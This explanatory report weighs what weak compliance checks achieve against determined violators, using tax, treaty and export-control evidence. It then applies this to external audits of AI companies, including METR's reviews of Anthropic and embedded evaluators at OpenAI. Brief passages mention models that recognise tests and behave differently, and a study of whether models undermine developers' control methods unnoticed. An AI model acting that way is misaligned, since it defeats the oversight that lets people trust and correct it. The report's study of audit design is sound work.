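# What compliance checks are worth when a determined violator can defeat them

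## What a weak check is and whom it catches

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic and found that it had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. The reviewers knew the answer was missing because Anthropic had told them, so the same review would probably not have caught a company that set out to deceive them.

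Verification means finding out whether a party keeps a rule that it has accepted or that the law imposes. Tax offices do this when they compare a return with an employer's payroll figures, anti-doping agencies when they test an athlete's urine, and arms inspectors when they count the missiles at a base. A check is weak if a party willing to put effort into concealment can usually break the rule and still pass. Some checks are weaker than others, and almost none are perfect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 briefing for US legislators, no treaty is "100% verifiable".

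People usually complain that weak checks burden the honest and let the guilty through. Whether that complaint is fair depends on who else the rule covers and how much harm each of them does. The question has become practical for AI companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish.

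### Four types of party

Parties subject to a rule differ in their intentions and in how much effort they make. A cooperative party intends to comply and gives checkers the information they ask for, but it can make mistakes. A careless party takes too little care to follow the rule, though it doesn't intend to break it. An opportunistic party breaks the rule when the gain looks larger than the risk, and makes little effort to hide the violation. A determined violator intends to break the rule and will work hard to hide it.

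Financial auditors use a simpler division. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing standards for use in many countries. Its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) classes a misstatement in a company's accounts as fraud if it was intentional and as an error if it was not. The board tells auditors that they are more likely to miss a fraud than an error, and that procedures which work well for errors "may not be effective in detecting fraud".

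A deliberate breach can still be easy to find. If a shopkeeper fraudulently understates the year's sales but keeps the till receipts in a drawer, an inspector who opens the drawer will find the fraud about as easily as an honest mistake in addition. That shopkeeper is an opportunist, whereas a determined violator puts money and effort into concealment.

Whether a check catches someone depends on their means as well as their willingness to cheat. The IAASB says that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by management than fraud by other employees, because managers can often manipulate the records or override the controls that would stop anyone else. If a junior clerk and a finance director are equally willing to cheat, the same audit is more likely to catch the clerk.

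The four types describe conduct towards one rule at one time, not general character. A company may be scrupulous about payroll tax and careless about fire doors, and an opportunist who decides that the risk has grown too large will behave like anyone else who complies until that judgement changes. The checker seldom knows in advance which type a given company or person is.

### Why one check has several detection probabilities

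Detection probability is the chance that a check finds a breach when there is one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, calculates it from two other probabilities. Selection probability is the chance that inspectors pick a defective item to examine, and identification probability is the chance that their measurement then reveals the defect. If inspectors examine half the items in a store, and their instrument detects a defect nine times out of ten, they have a 45% chance (0.5 × 0.9) of finding any given defective item.

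The IAEA commonly plans its samples to give a low (20%), medium (50%) or high (90%) chance of detection. It cautions that the actual chance can be lower than planned, because a measurement may miss a defect in the sample.

The same arithmetic explains why sloppy parties are easy to catch. Suppose the store holds five independent defects instead of one. Each still has a 55% chance of escaping, but all five escape only about 5% of the time, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. A careless party tends to break a rule often and in plain view, and one discovery usually makes the inspector look harder at the rest. A cooperative party with a single mistake is harder to catch, but it hands over whatever the inspector asks for, so the inspector can still find the mistake.

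Concealment lowers one or both of the same two factors. The IAEA defines concealment methods as actions that reduce the probability of detection. A violator who brings either factor close to zero need not worry about the other. Inspectors who examine every item on a list have a 100% chance of selecting any item on it, but no chance of selecting one that was left off. Saying that a check "detects 80% of breaches" therefore means little without specifying whose breaches they are.

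The Anthropic survey shows this on a small scale. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recounts that Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic went back to those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

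METR also objected that "unlikely" was the lowest answer on the form and covered everything from 0 to 50%, far too wide a range to show that a risk is very low. Both faults lay in material that Anthropic had handed over. Of the follow-up conversations METR saw only summaries. It had no reason to think that the company had put strong pressure on the five, but a false summary would have looked much the same as a true one. (METR agreed that the risk from the model was very low, largely on evidence from outside the report.)

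Later in the year, METR reviewed Anthropic's next risk report with far more internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That finding is more serious than a miscounted answer, but it still relied on data that Anthropic chose to share.

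People who design AI audits accept the same limit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade audits by assurance level, which is how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They expect a moderate-assurance audit, which takes months and includes staff interviews and internal documents, to expose "negligence and sloppiness" in safety practices but not sophisticated fraud. Auditors at that level assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

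### Four questions to keep apart

The Congressional Research Service says treaty verification has three aims: detecting violations, deterring them, and building confidence that the treaty is working. It counts the burdens of concealment as part of deterrence. A state that wants to hide a forbidden activity may have to build new facilities or alter old ones, which adds expense and may leave it less sure that the hidden weapons would be of much military use.

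It is better to give that price a question of its own, because a determined violator may pay it and go ahead. One can then ask of any check:

- What does it find?
- What does it prevent, because someone who would have broken the rule decides against it?
- How much more does a breach cost those who commit it anyway?
- What do people do with a clean result, meaning the outcome of a check that found no breach?

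The number of breaches a check detects doesn't show how useful it is. A check that finds nothing for ten years may have deterred everybody or missed every breach. A check that detects and prevents many breaches can still do harm if its clean results create false assurance, which is more confidence in a party's compliance than the results support, and others drop precautions they should have kept.

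### An invented example

The numbers that follow are invented. One rule applies to 1,000 parties. Of these, 800 are cooperative, and 5% of them have made a mistake they have not noticed, which makes 40 breaches. Another 150 are careless, and 60% of those are in breach, which adds 90. The remaining 50, made up of 40 opportunistic parties and 10 determined violators, all break the rule. That gives 180 breaches, fewer than 6% of them by determined violators.

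A regulator now introduces a weak check. It finds 80% of the breaches that nobody has concealed, and the parties correct them. It deters 30 of the 40 opportunists and catches 8 of the other 10, but it catches none of the determined violators.

| Type of party | Parties | Breaches before | Deterred | Found and corrected | Breaches left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 800 | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 |
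| Careless | 150 | 90 | 0 | 72 | 18 |
| Opportunistic | 40 | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Determined | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | 30 | 112 | 38 |

The number of breaches falls from 180 to 38, or by 79%. Of the 142 breaches eliminated, 104, or nearly three quarters, came from parties that never meant to break the rule. The check finds 112 of the 150 breaches that deterrence does not prevent, an average detection probability of about 75%, but the probability is zero for the ten that are concealed.

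A determined violator's breach plausibly does more harm than an ordinary one, since few people would go to the trouble of elaborate concealment for a breach that gained them little. If an ordinary breach does one unit of harm and a determined violator's does 100, the check reduces total harm from 170 + 1,000 = 1,170 units to 28 + 1,000 = 1,028. It removes 79% of the breaches but only 12% of the harm.

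Even if the check found every unconcealed breach, harm would fall by only 15%, to 1,000 units. A different measure that stopped two of the ten determined violators and nobody else would remove 200 units, more than the 142 that the weak check removes.

The result depends heavily on the multiplier of 100. If a determined violator's breach does *k* times the harm of an ordinary one, total harm at the start is 170 + 10*k*, and the check removes 142 units of it. When *k* is 1, the check removes the original 79% of the harm. When *k* is 17, the ten concealed breaches do as much harm as all the others combined, and the check removes 42%. When *k* is 1,000, it removes 1.4%.

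The value of a weak check therefore depends on whether harm comes from many ordinary breaches or from a few concealed ones. Such a check can largely solve bad bookkeeping across thousands of small firms, but it may do little about one hidden weapons programme. Even when it removes only a small share of the total harm, it still removes the same 142 units whatever the value of *k*, and that may be reason enough to run it if it is cheap. The 79% does not, however, measure how safe everyone now is.

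The table simplifies in several ways. It leaves out false alarms, where a check reports a breach that never happened. It also assumes that correcting a breach undoes its harm, which often makes deterrence look less useful than it is. If the check had deterred nobody, it would have caught 32 of the 40 opportunists and left 8 breaches in that row instead of 2, a difference of only six. But when the damage is done before the inspector arrives, preventing 30 breaches is worth much more than correcting 30 later. Finally, the table assumes that the check doesn't change what determined violators do. In practice, it might force them to spend more or cheat on a smaller scale, or their clean results might win them trust that they then abuse.

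The table also assumes that someone acts on what the check finds. The Congressional Research Service divides verification into five components: the treaty's language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. Monitoring and analysis establish what the other side is doing, usually with some uncertainty. Evaluation is the decision whether those findings amount to a violation, which the Service describes as essentially political. Resolution is the response that follows. A breach can be detected and still go uncorrected because the evidence was ambiguous or because nobody wanted a dispute.

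A real regulator does not have the table's column of parties, so someone has to guess the mix, and the guess shapes the check. During the 1970s and 1980s, many in the United States assumed that the Soviet Union would look for ways to cheat. According to the Congressional Research Service, some of them drew up elaborate scenarios of how it might do so, and negotiators then sought monitoring provisions that would expose such schemes. In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then US secretary of defense, told senators that a new treaty with Russia on nuclear warheads needed no detailed verification because neither side had an interest in evading it. Each country declared how many warheads it counted under the limit. If Rumsfeld had been wrong about Russia's intentions, the treaty would have given the United States no way to confirm the declared number.

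## Finding mistakes and carelessness

In the invented example, nearly three quarters of the breaches that the weak check eliminated were unintentional. That share was an assumption, and the check's estimated value depends heavily on it. In the 1990s, scholars of international relations argued about the real share, and some of the best evidence on it comes from tax audits.

### Why states break treaties

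*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states seldom break treaties on purpose, and gives three more common reasons for violations. Treaty language is often ambiguous, so two governments can read the same clause differently in good faith. Some governments lack the staff, money or technical knowledge to do what they promised, particularly when the promise concerns the behaviour of private firms. For example, a state that agrees to cut sulphur dioxide has to write regulations and enforce them on power stations and drivers. Large economic changes also take time, so a state on its way to compliance can look like a violator in the early years.

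Chayes and Chayes's clearest numbers come from the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. Four years after states signed it, only about half the members had fully reported their annual consumption of CFCs, the main chemicals. An expert group recognised that the great majority of the others were developing countries, most of which could not comply without technical help. Fining them would not have produced the missing figures. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommended better ways to settle disputes over what a treaty means, technical and financial assistance, and transparency about each state's actions, with coercion reserved for egregious cases.

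They offered little evidence on how rare deliberate breaches are. They conceded that nobody can measure the overall level of treaty compliance, and asked how Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should be weighed against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They took a general tendency to comply as their working assumption. To show that deliberate breaches are rare, they appealed to "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs" and cited the political scientist Robert Keohane. Keohane had found only forty interesting cases in two centuries of US history in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply.

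Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance with treaties was generally good but disputed the reason for it. They argued that states choose which treaties to sign, and that most of these require only modest departures from what the states would have done anyway. They called the size of that departure the depth of cooperation. A state gains little by cheating on a shallow treaty, so its compliance is weak evidence of what it would do if it had more to gain.

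They illustrated this with a model of two countries that agree to cut tariffs. Both do better if both cut, but each does better still if it keeps its own tariff high while the other cuts. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and making cheating unprofitable takes a longer punishment. In their numerical example, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5% cut, while even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the payoffs they assumed.

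Downs and colleagues proposed two tests. If enforcement hardly matters, there should be many treaties under which states made drastic policy changes without the threat of punishment. If breaches are mostly innocent, they should stem from ambiguity, incapacity or unforeseen change rather than from an advantage to the violator.

The record on depth mostly supports the sceptics. The SALT II arms treaty of the 1970s left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. When trade rules became stricter in the 1990s, governments also made it much easier for a wronged country to retaliate. The START treaty is awkward for the sceptics because it cut strategic nuclear warheads by 40% and had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues replied that the baseline was the behaviour of a Soviet system that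 no longer existed. They may be right, but measuring depth requires a guess about what a state would have done without the treaty, and either side can adjust that guess to suit its theory.

The evidence on motives is also mixed. After the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than its announced size, which is hard to explain by vague treaty wording. Governments that broke world trade rules to protect their farmers seldom claimed to be confused about what their trading partners expected. But Downs and colleagues chose these cases as counterexamples and did not present them as typical, so the cases don't show how often breaches are deliberate either.

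Both sides cite the case of oil tankers. Until 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were difficult to monitor and they continued. New rules then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance rose to nearly 100%. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that port authorities could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Breaches became easier to see and more expensive at the same time, so we cannot tell from this case which change raised compliance.

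A state's behavior after a breach is discovered can help show the cause. If clearer wording, money or training stops the breaches, ambiguity or incapacity probably caused them. If they persist in states that could easily comply, and cluster where there is most to gain, the cause was probably self-interest. The missing reports under the Montreal Protocol fit ambiguity or incapacity fairly well, since the treaty's secretariat and members worked to improve reporting and had some success. Overfishing under eleven international fisheries commissions fits self-interest. According to Downs and colleagues, the main violators were often developed states that could have afforded to monitor their catches but saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen while others ignored the rules.

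A government gains almost nothing by reporting late, whereas an extra catch of fish is worth money. The two theories are therefore less opposed than they first appear, because under both, mistakes should make up most breaches of rules that bring little benefit to break. A check that finds only mistakes suits such rules, but it will probably catch a smaller share of the breaches that matter as a rule becomes more demanding.

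### What random tax audits found

Tax authorities can do something that students of treaties cannot, which is to pick thousands of people at random and examine each of them. Ordinary audits concentrate on suspicious returns and so give a distorted picture of everyone else. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed an experiment in Denmark that covered a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. Inspectors thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and deliberately left the other half alone. (The experiment's second year, which used letters threatening an audit, concerned deterrence.)

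Evasion depended mostly on whether someone else had already reported the income to the tax authority. Employers, banks and other third parties send the authority their own figures for what they paid a taxpayer, and the evasion rate for this income was close to zero. The rate was substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported, such as much self-employment income. Overall evasion was still modest because third parties report most Danish income.

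Overall tax evasion can be low even when people evade heavily on income that nobody else reports. Suppose, using invented rates, that third parties report 95% of all income, and that people evade tax on 0.5% of that income and 40% of the rest. Overall evasion is then about 2.5% of income (0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 40%), and about four fifths of it comes from the 5% of income that third parties don't report.

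The title of the Danish paper asks whether people who pay their taxes are unwilling to cheat or unable to. If character were the main influence, evasion should look similar for both kinds of income, since the society, tax law and inspectors are the same. A large gap between them suggests that many people report their wages honestly because a false figure would contradict the employer's. This report would class such people as opportunists, although they appear cooperative.

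The gap probably reflects more than temptation. People who want to evade tax may prefer to work for themselves, in which case their character explains part of the gap. Self-employment income is also harder to work out than a salary. A plumber has to decide which expenses count and keep every receipt, while an employee can copy one number from a payslip. Third-party reporting therefore prevents honest errors as well as lies, and some of the misreporting that inspectors found in self-reported income was probably accidental.

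An audit is poorly suited to distinguishing honest mistakes from deliberate evasion. It compares the figure on the return with the figure the inspector thinks is correct, and a forgotten invoice leaves the same difference as a hidden one. The pattern of errors gives some indication of intent. Honest slips should sometimes cost the taxpayer money, so if nearly all the errors on a set of returns reduce the tax due, bad arithmetic alone doesn't explain them. This test is imperfect because people are more likely to notice and fix mistakes that cost them money. An auditor who needs to prove intent usually has to look beyond the accounts, to messages, witnesses or a second set of books.

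Random audits are also a weak check, in that determined violators can defeat them. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2017) notes that they uncover unreported self-employment income, abuse of tax credits and other fairly simple evasion, but miss the sophisticated schemes of the very wealthy. The true gap in evasion between income that an employer or bank reports and income that only the taxpayer reports is thus probably wider than audits show, since the income that inspectors miss has seldom been reported by an employer or bank.

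### Mistakes that companies report themselves

Outside tax, some of the best official figures on unintended breaches come from US export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, encourages companies to report their own suspected violations. Of all the disclosures BIS received and resolved in fiscal year 2006, 52% turned out to involve no violation and 48% ended in a warning letter, according to its *Voluntary Self-Disclosure Cases*. The year before, the shares were 55% and 42%, according to BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*. The law firm Winston & Strawn cites a BIS statement that, historically, fewer than 3% of disclosures have led to a civil penalty.

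About half of the companies that reported themselves had not broken the rules. This suggests that even firms trying to comply often could not tell what the rules required, a problem Chayes and Chayes would call ambiguity.

These shares do not measure how much illegal exporting is accidental. Smugglers do not normally report themselves, so the disclosures come almost entirely from cooperative and careless companies. A warning letter is not proof that a breach was innocent either, because BIS gives "great weight" to disclosure when it sets a penalty.

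Disclosures of serious breaches have grown. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Disclosure Policy Changes Viewed as Helpful but Questions Remain* (2024) reported an 80% increase in 2023. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Voluntary Self Disclosure Changes Codified* gives a rise of nearly 30% over the twelve months after BIS changed its disclosure policy. The new policy, which BIS wrote into its regulations in 2024, gave more companies reason to disclose, because a company that decides not to disclose a significant breach can face a heavier penalty if the bureau finds out. The increases therefore don't show that companies were breaking the rules more often.

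BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* gives the latest totals. The bureau issued 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative enforcement actions, or more than eight letters for each action, and its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions. It also carried out 1,840 checks on the foreign recipients of exports. The totals do not show how many letters followed a disclosure, but they suggest that BIS considers most of the breaches it deals with too minor to punish.

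Carelessness can still be expensive. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke describes how a Chinese subsidiary of the German company Exyte was involved in 13 transfers of equipment to a blacklisted Chinese chipmaker. The subsidiary allegedly knew who the customer was but did not realise that transfers within China needed a US licence. Brundage and colleagues expect audits of AI companies to expose this kind of negligence. Exyte investigated and reported itself, but still paid $1.5 million for transferring goods worth about $2.8 million. The law firm warns that if such penalties become common, companies may prefer to settle these problems internally. BIS would then learn of fewer mistakes, which would probably make its figures look better.

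### What finding a mistake achieves

The most obvious benefit of finding mistakes is being able to correct them, but the value of correction varies a great deal. A taxpayer who left out an invoice can pay the missing tax with interest, which leaves the treasury with about as much as it should have had. In the Exyte case, the 884 items had already reached the chipmaker, so the company could only improve its controls before the next sale.

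Other parties can also learn from a disclosed mistake. Dale (2024) reported in *Compliance Week* that BIS had studied universities' disclosures and sent academic institutions guidance with examples of what had gone wrong. A university that has never been inspected can use that guidance to avoid the same errors. BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure* notes that disclosures can also point the bureau towards breaches by others.

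When many competent parties make the same mistake, the rule may be at fault, and the parties sometimes discover this by arguing. During the 1970s the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while it worked on them, although its arms agreement with the Soviet Union forbade deliberate concealment from the other side's satellites. Chayes and Chayes recount that the next treaty, SALT II, settled the matter by banning shelters that interfered with verification.

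Reducing mistakes can also make deliberate breaches easier to find. As an invented example, suppose an inspectorate has 200 unexplained discrepancies, five of which are deliberate breaches, and has time to investigate 20. If it can't tell them apart in advance, each deliberate breach has a 10% chance of being investigated. If better guidance and prompt corrections reduce the innocent discrepancies from 195 to 35, only 40 discrepancies remain in total, and the chance rises to 50%.

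Chayes and Chayes similarly argue that when a state has to explain suspicious conduct, its partners can examine each excuse and reject those that fail, until ambiguous behaviour becomes a clear violation. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although a treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. For years it said the radar was for tracking objects in space. After repeated challenges, it admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar.

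The sorting takes time, and minor disclosures can overwhelm an agency as easily as help it. Export Compliance Daily reported that Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's top enforcement official, wanted agents to spend less time on paperwork errors and more on serious threats to national security. Under the 2024 rules, BIS resolves minor and technical disclosures within 60 days and assigns an agent and a lawyer to the significant ones. The sorting helps with deliberate breaches only if they leave some trace among the discrepancies. The Krasnoyarsk radar was bound to leave one because it was far too big to hide.

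## Audits of AI companies

American satellites could photograph the Krasnoyarsk radar, but most of the evidence about an AI company is stored on its own servers or known to its staff. An outside auditor sees that evidence only if the company agrees to show it.

### What an auditor needs to see

Brundage and colleagues count an AI system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than about a year behind the best. They want auditors of the companies that build such systems to examine the models and the filters and security measures around them. The auditors would also check how much computing hardware the company has, how well the company protects it and which projects use it. Finally, they would examine governance, including who can approve a release, how staff report incidents and whether safety teams face pressure to sign off early.

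Testing the finished model covers only part of what an audit needs to check. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Companies use models internally long before releasing them, and some of the worst risks may arise then. The risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs. Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident of 2026, named after a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

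Companies have reasons not to publish everything an auditor would want. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to show the material to outside evaluators, who then publish evidence and conclusions. The public therefore has to trust the evaluators, who in turn have to trust that they have seen what matters.

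An auditor can check whether the documents they are given agree with each other, but will find it much harder to notice that one is missing. Brundage and colleagues' main remedy is compute accounting, or tracking how a company used its computing power. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so an undisclosed training run should leave a gap in the accounts. They concede that this is technically difficult, and that auditors doing cheaper audits will probably have to trust the company's figures.

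### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, the auditor takes less for granted. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | Can detect | Cannot detect | Expected to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Already in January 2026 |
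| 2 (moderate) | Months | $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; basic security failures | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 (high) | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as collusion among several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
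| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that even well-funded designers have not thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, auditors send questions to several versions of a model and can switch some of its safety filters on and off. They also interview key staff and read an organisation chart and the company's written statements, which they take largely at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Readers would learn little from this about the company's other systems.

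Level 2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests, test the model without its safeguards, and compare release records with what staff say in interviews. They also check that the model they are examining is the one customers receive. These checks should expose a careless company, and probably an opportunistic one that has made little effort to hide its violations. But the auditors still rely on the company's honesty, and on the areas they sample being representative.

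At level 3 the auditors can look inside every model, examine any decision and interview anyone relevant, and someone other than the audited company pays them. Brundage and colleagues expect this to catch most concealment, but they think a very sceptical outsider would not rely on it when the stakes were very high. Only level 4 is designed on the assumption that a well-funded company is determined to cheat. It calls for several independently chosen teams, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and hardware that keeps records nobody can alter unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues compare it to the verification rival states would demand of each other.

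Brundage and colleagues nevertheless recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. One reason is that level 3 looked very difficult and level 4 infeasible when they wrote, so the realistic alternative to a weak audit was a company's self-assessment. Weak audits also find real problems. British and American government testers found safety faults in models before release, and the developers fixed them. Auditors who visit several companies can spread good practice, and early customs about access may shape later law.

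Most of these benefits come from companies that want to know about their faults, and the argument doesn't require an auditor who can defeat a determined violator. But the claim that modest audits will lead to stronger ones is a prediction. A company that can advertise a favourable level 1 audit costing half a million dollars may see little reason to pay several million a year for a stronger audit that is more likely to embarrass it.

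### Right about the system, wrong about the company

Auditors can reach a correct conclusion about what they examined and still leave people with the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

A company usually runs many models at once, including research versions and versions built for particular customers. An auditor may find the best-known model well controlled but never examine an internal tool with far more permissions. Suppose a company has 20 systems and one is dangerous. An auditor who picks four at random has a 20% chance of including it. If the company chooses the four, it will tend to offer its flagship products, which get the most attention from its own safety staff. The chance may then be close to zero, even if nobody means to mislead the auditor.

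Systems also change after an audit. A company can leave a model untouched but connect it to a new tool or relax a filter, and the audit then no longer describes the current system. Combining safe parts can also make a system unsafe. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in ordinary conversation may still do harm as part of a program that chains many steps together.

Auditors can also err about security, because a company may protect its public service well but leave the stored model exposed. Anyone who steals the model can run it without the safeguards that the auditors judged effective. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

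All of these errors can occur without dishonesty, so Brundage and colleagues want every finding presented in the context of the whole company. They also want the frequency of audits to match how quickly things change, with automated monitoring for the parts that change fast and perhaps a yearly review for slower ones such as safety culture.

### METR inside Anthropic

The terms of access for METR's reviews of Anthropic varied considerably within one year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. This desk review falls short of even level 1 because the reviewers tested no models for it.

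METR agreed to the terms of that review, which appeared on 20 October 2026, before Anthropic announced better ones on 15 October. Under the new terms, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish.

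An audited company can still have broad power to redact the auditor's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but could not stop METR from disclosing the redactions or telling readers whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

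Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's study of how much faster Anthropic had become at improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent just over eleven weeks on the study, or roughly 28 person-weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI.

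METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed, also with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

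These results bear on a claim Anthropic made publicly in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible.

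METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought that describing this result as "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

Anthropic's wording was arithmetically defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader of the public report would not have guessed how close the company was to the threshold, or how unsure it was about which side it was on. An auditor who took the company's public statements at face value would have missed this. METR found it because Anthropic had handed over the material, as it had with the miscounted survey answer.

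The November assessment comes closest to level 2. It lasted nearly three months, drew on interviews and internal data, and reached conclusions that differed from the company's. It was narrower than a full level 2 audit because it focused on the speed of research and did not assess the company's safety and security as a whole. It could have missed a careless security team or a badly monitored internal system that had little to do with research speed. It could also have missed a training run that was missing from the data METR received.

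Working in the building may make concealment somewhat harder. Evaluators who sit near engineers and use the same tools can come across things that nobody chose to show them, and more people would have to cooperate to keep a secret from them. The arrangement could also grow towards level 3 if it continues for years, but METR would need the authority to examine anything it chose, and some oversight body would have to receive its reports unredacted.

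### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

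Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside an AI company for four months, within agreed limits on access. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to control them, including whether training encourages such behaviour and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it. Apollo may explain publicly what conditions it worked under and what it could not do.

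Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller project. Over six weeks, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and judge how well those tests work.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the pilot may well satisfy OpenAI's separate pledge to the White House.

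Transluce's six weeks match level 1 in length, although working on site and reviewing internal tests goes beyond what level 1 normally involves. Apollo's four months are closer to level 2, within a limited field. In both cases, the assessors would miss any problem outside the agreed scope and any system they had never heard of.

Dividing the work among four organisations also makes abstraction errors more likely. Each could be right about its own part while all four miss a serious risk that falls between the parts. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to combine the specialists' findings and take responsibility for a conclusion about the company, but four separate agreements do not give anyone that role.

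The field is a little behind the timetable of January 2026. Level 2 was due by the middle of the year, but by December only a handful of engagements met even part of its description. Nothing that Anthropic or OpenAI announced in the autumn amounts to level 3, so the early-2027 date for that level looks optimistic. Brundage and colleagues made their later dates conditional on large investments starting soon, and the late-2027 date for level 4 also depends on hardware and record-keeping methods that were not ready when they wrote.

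### Could the audits become a formality?

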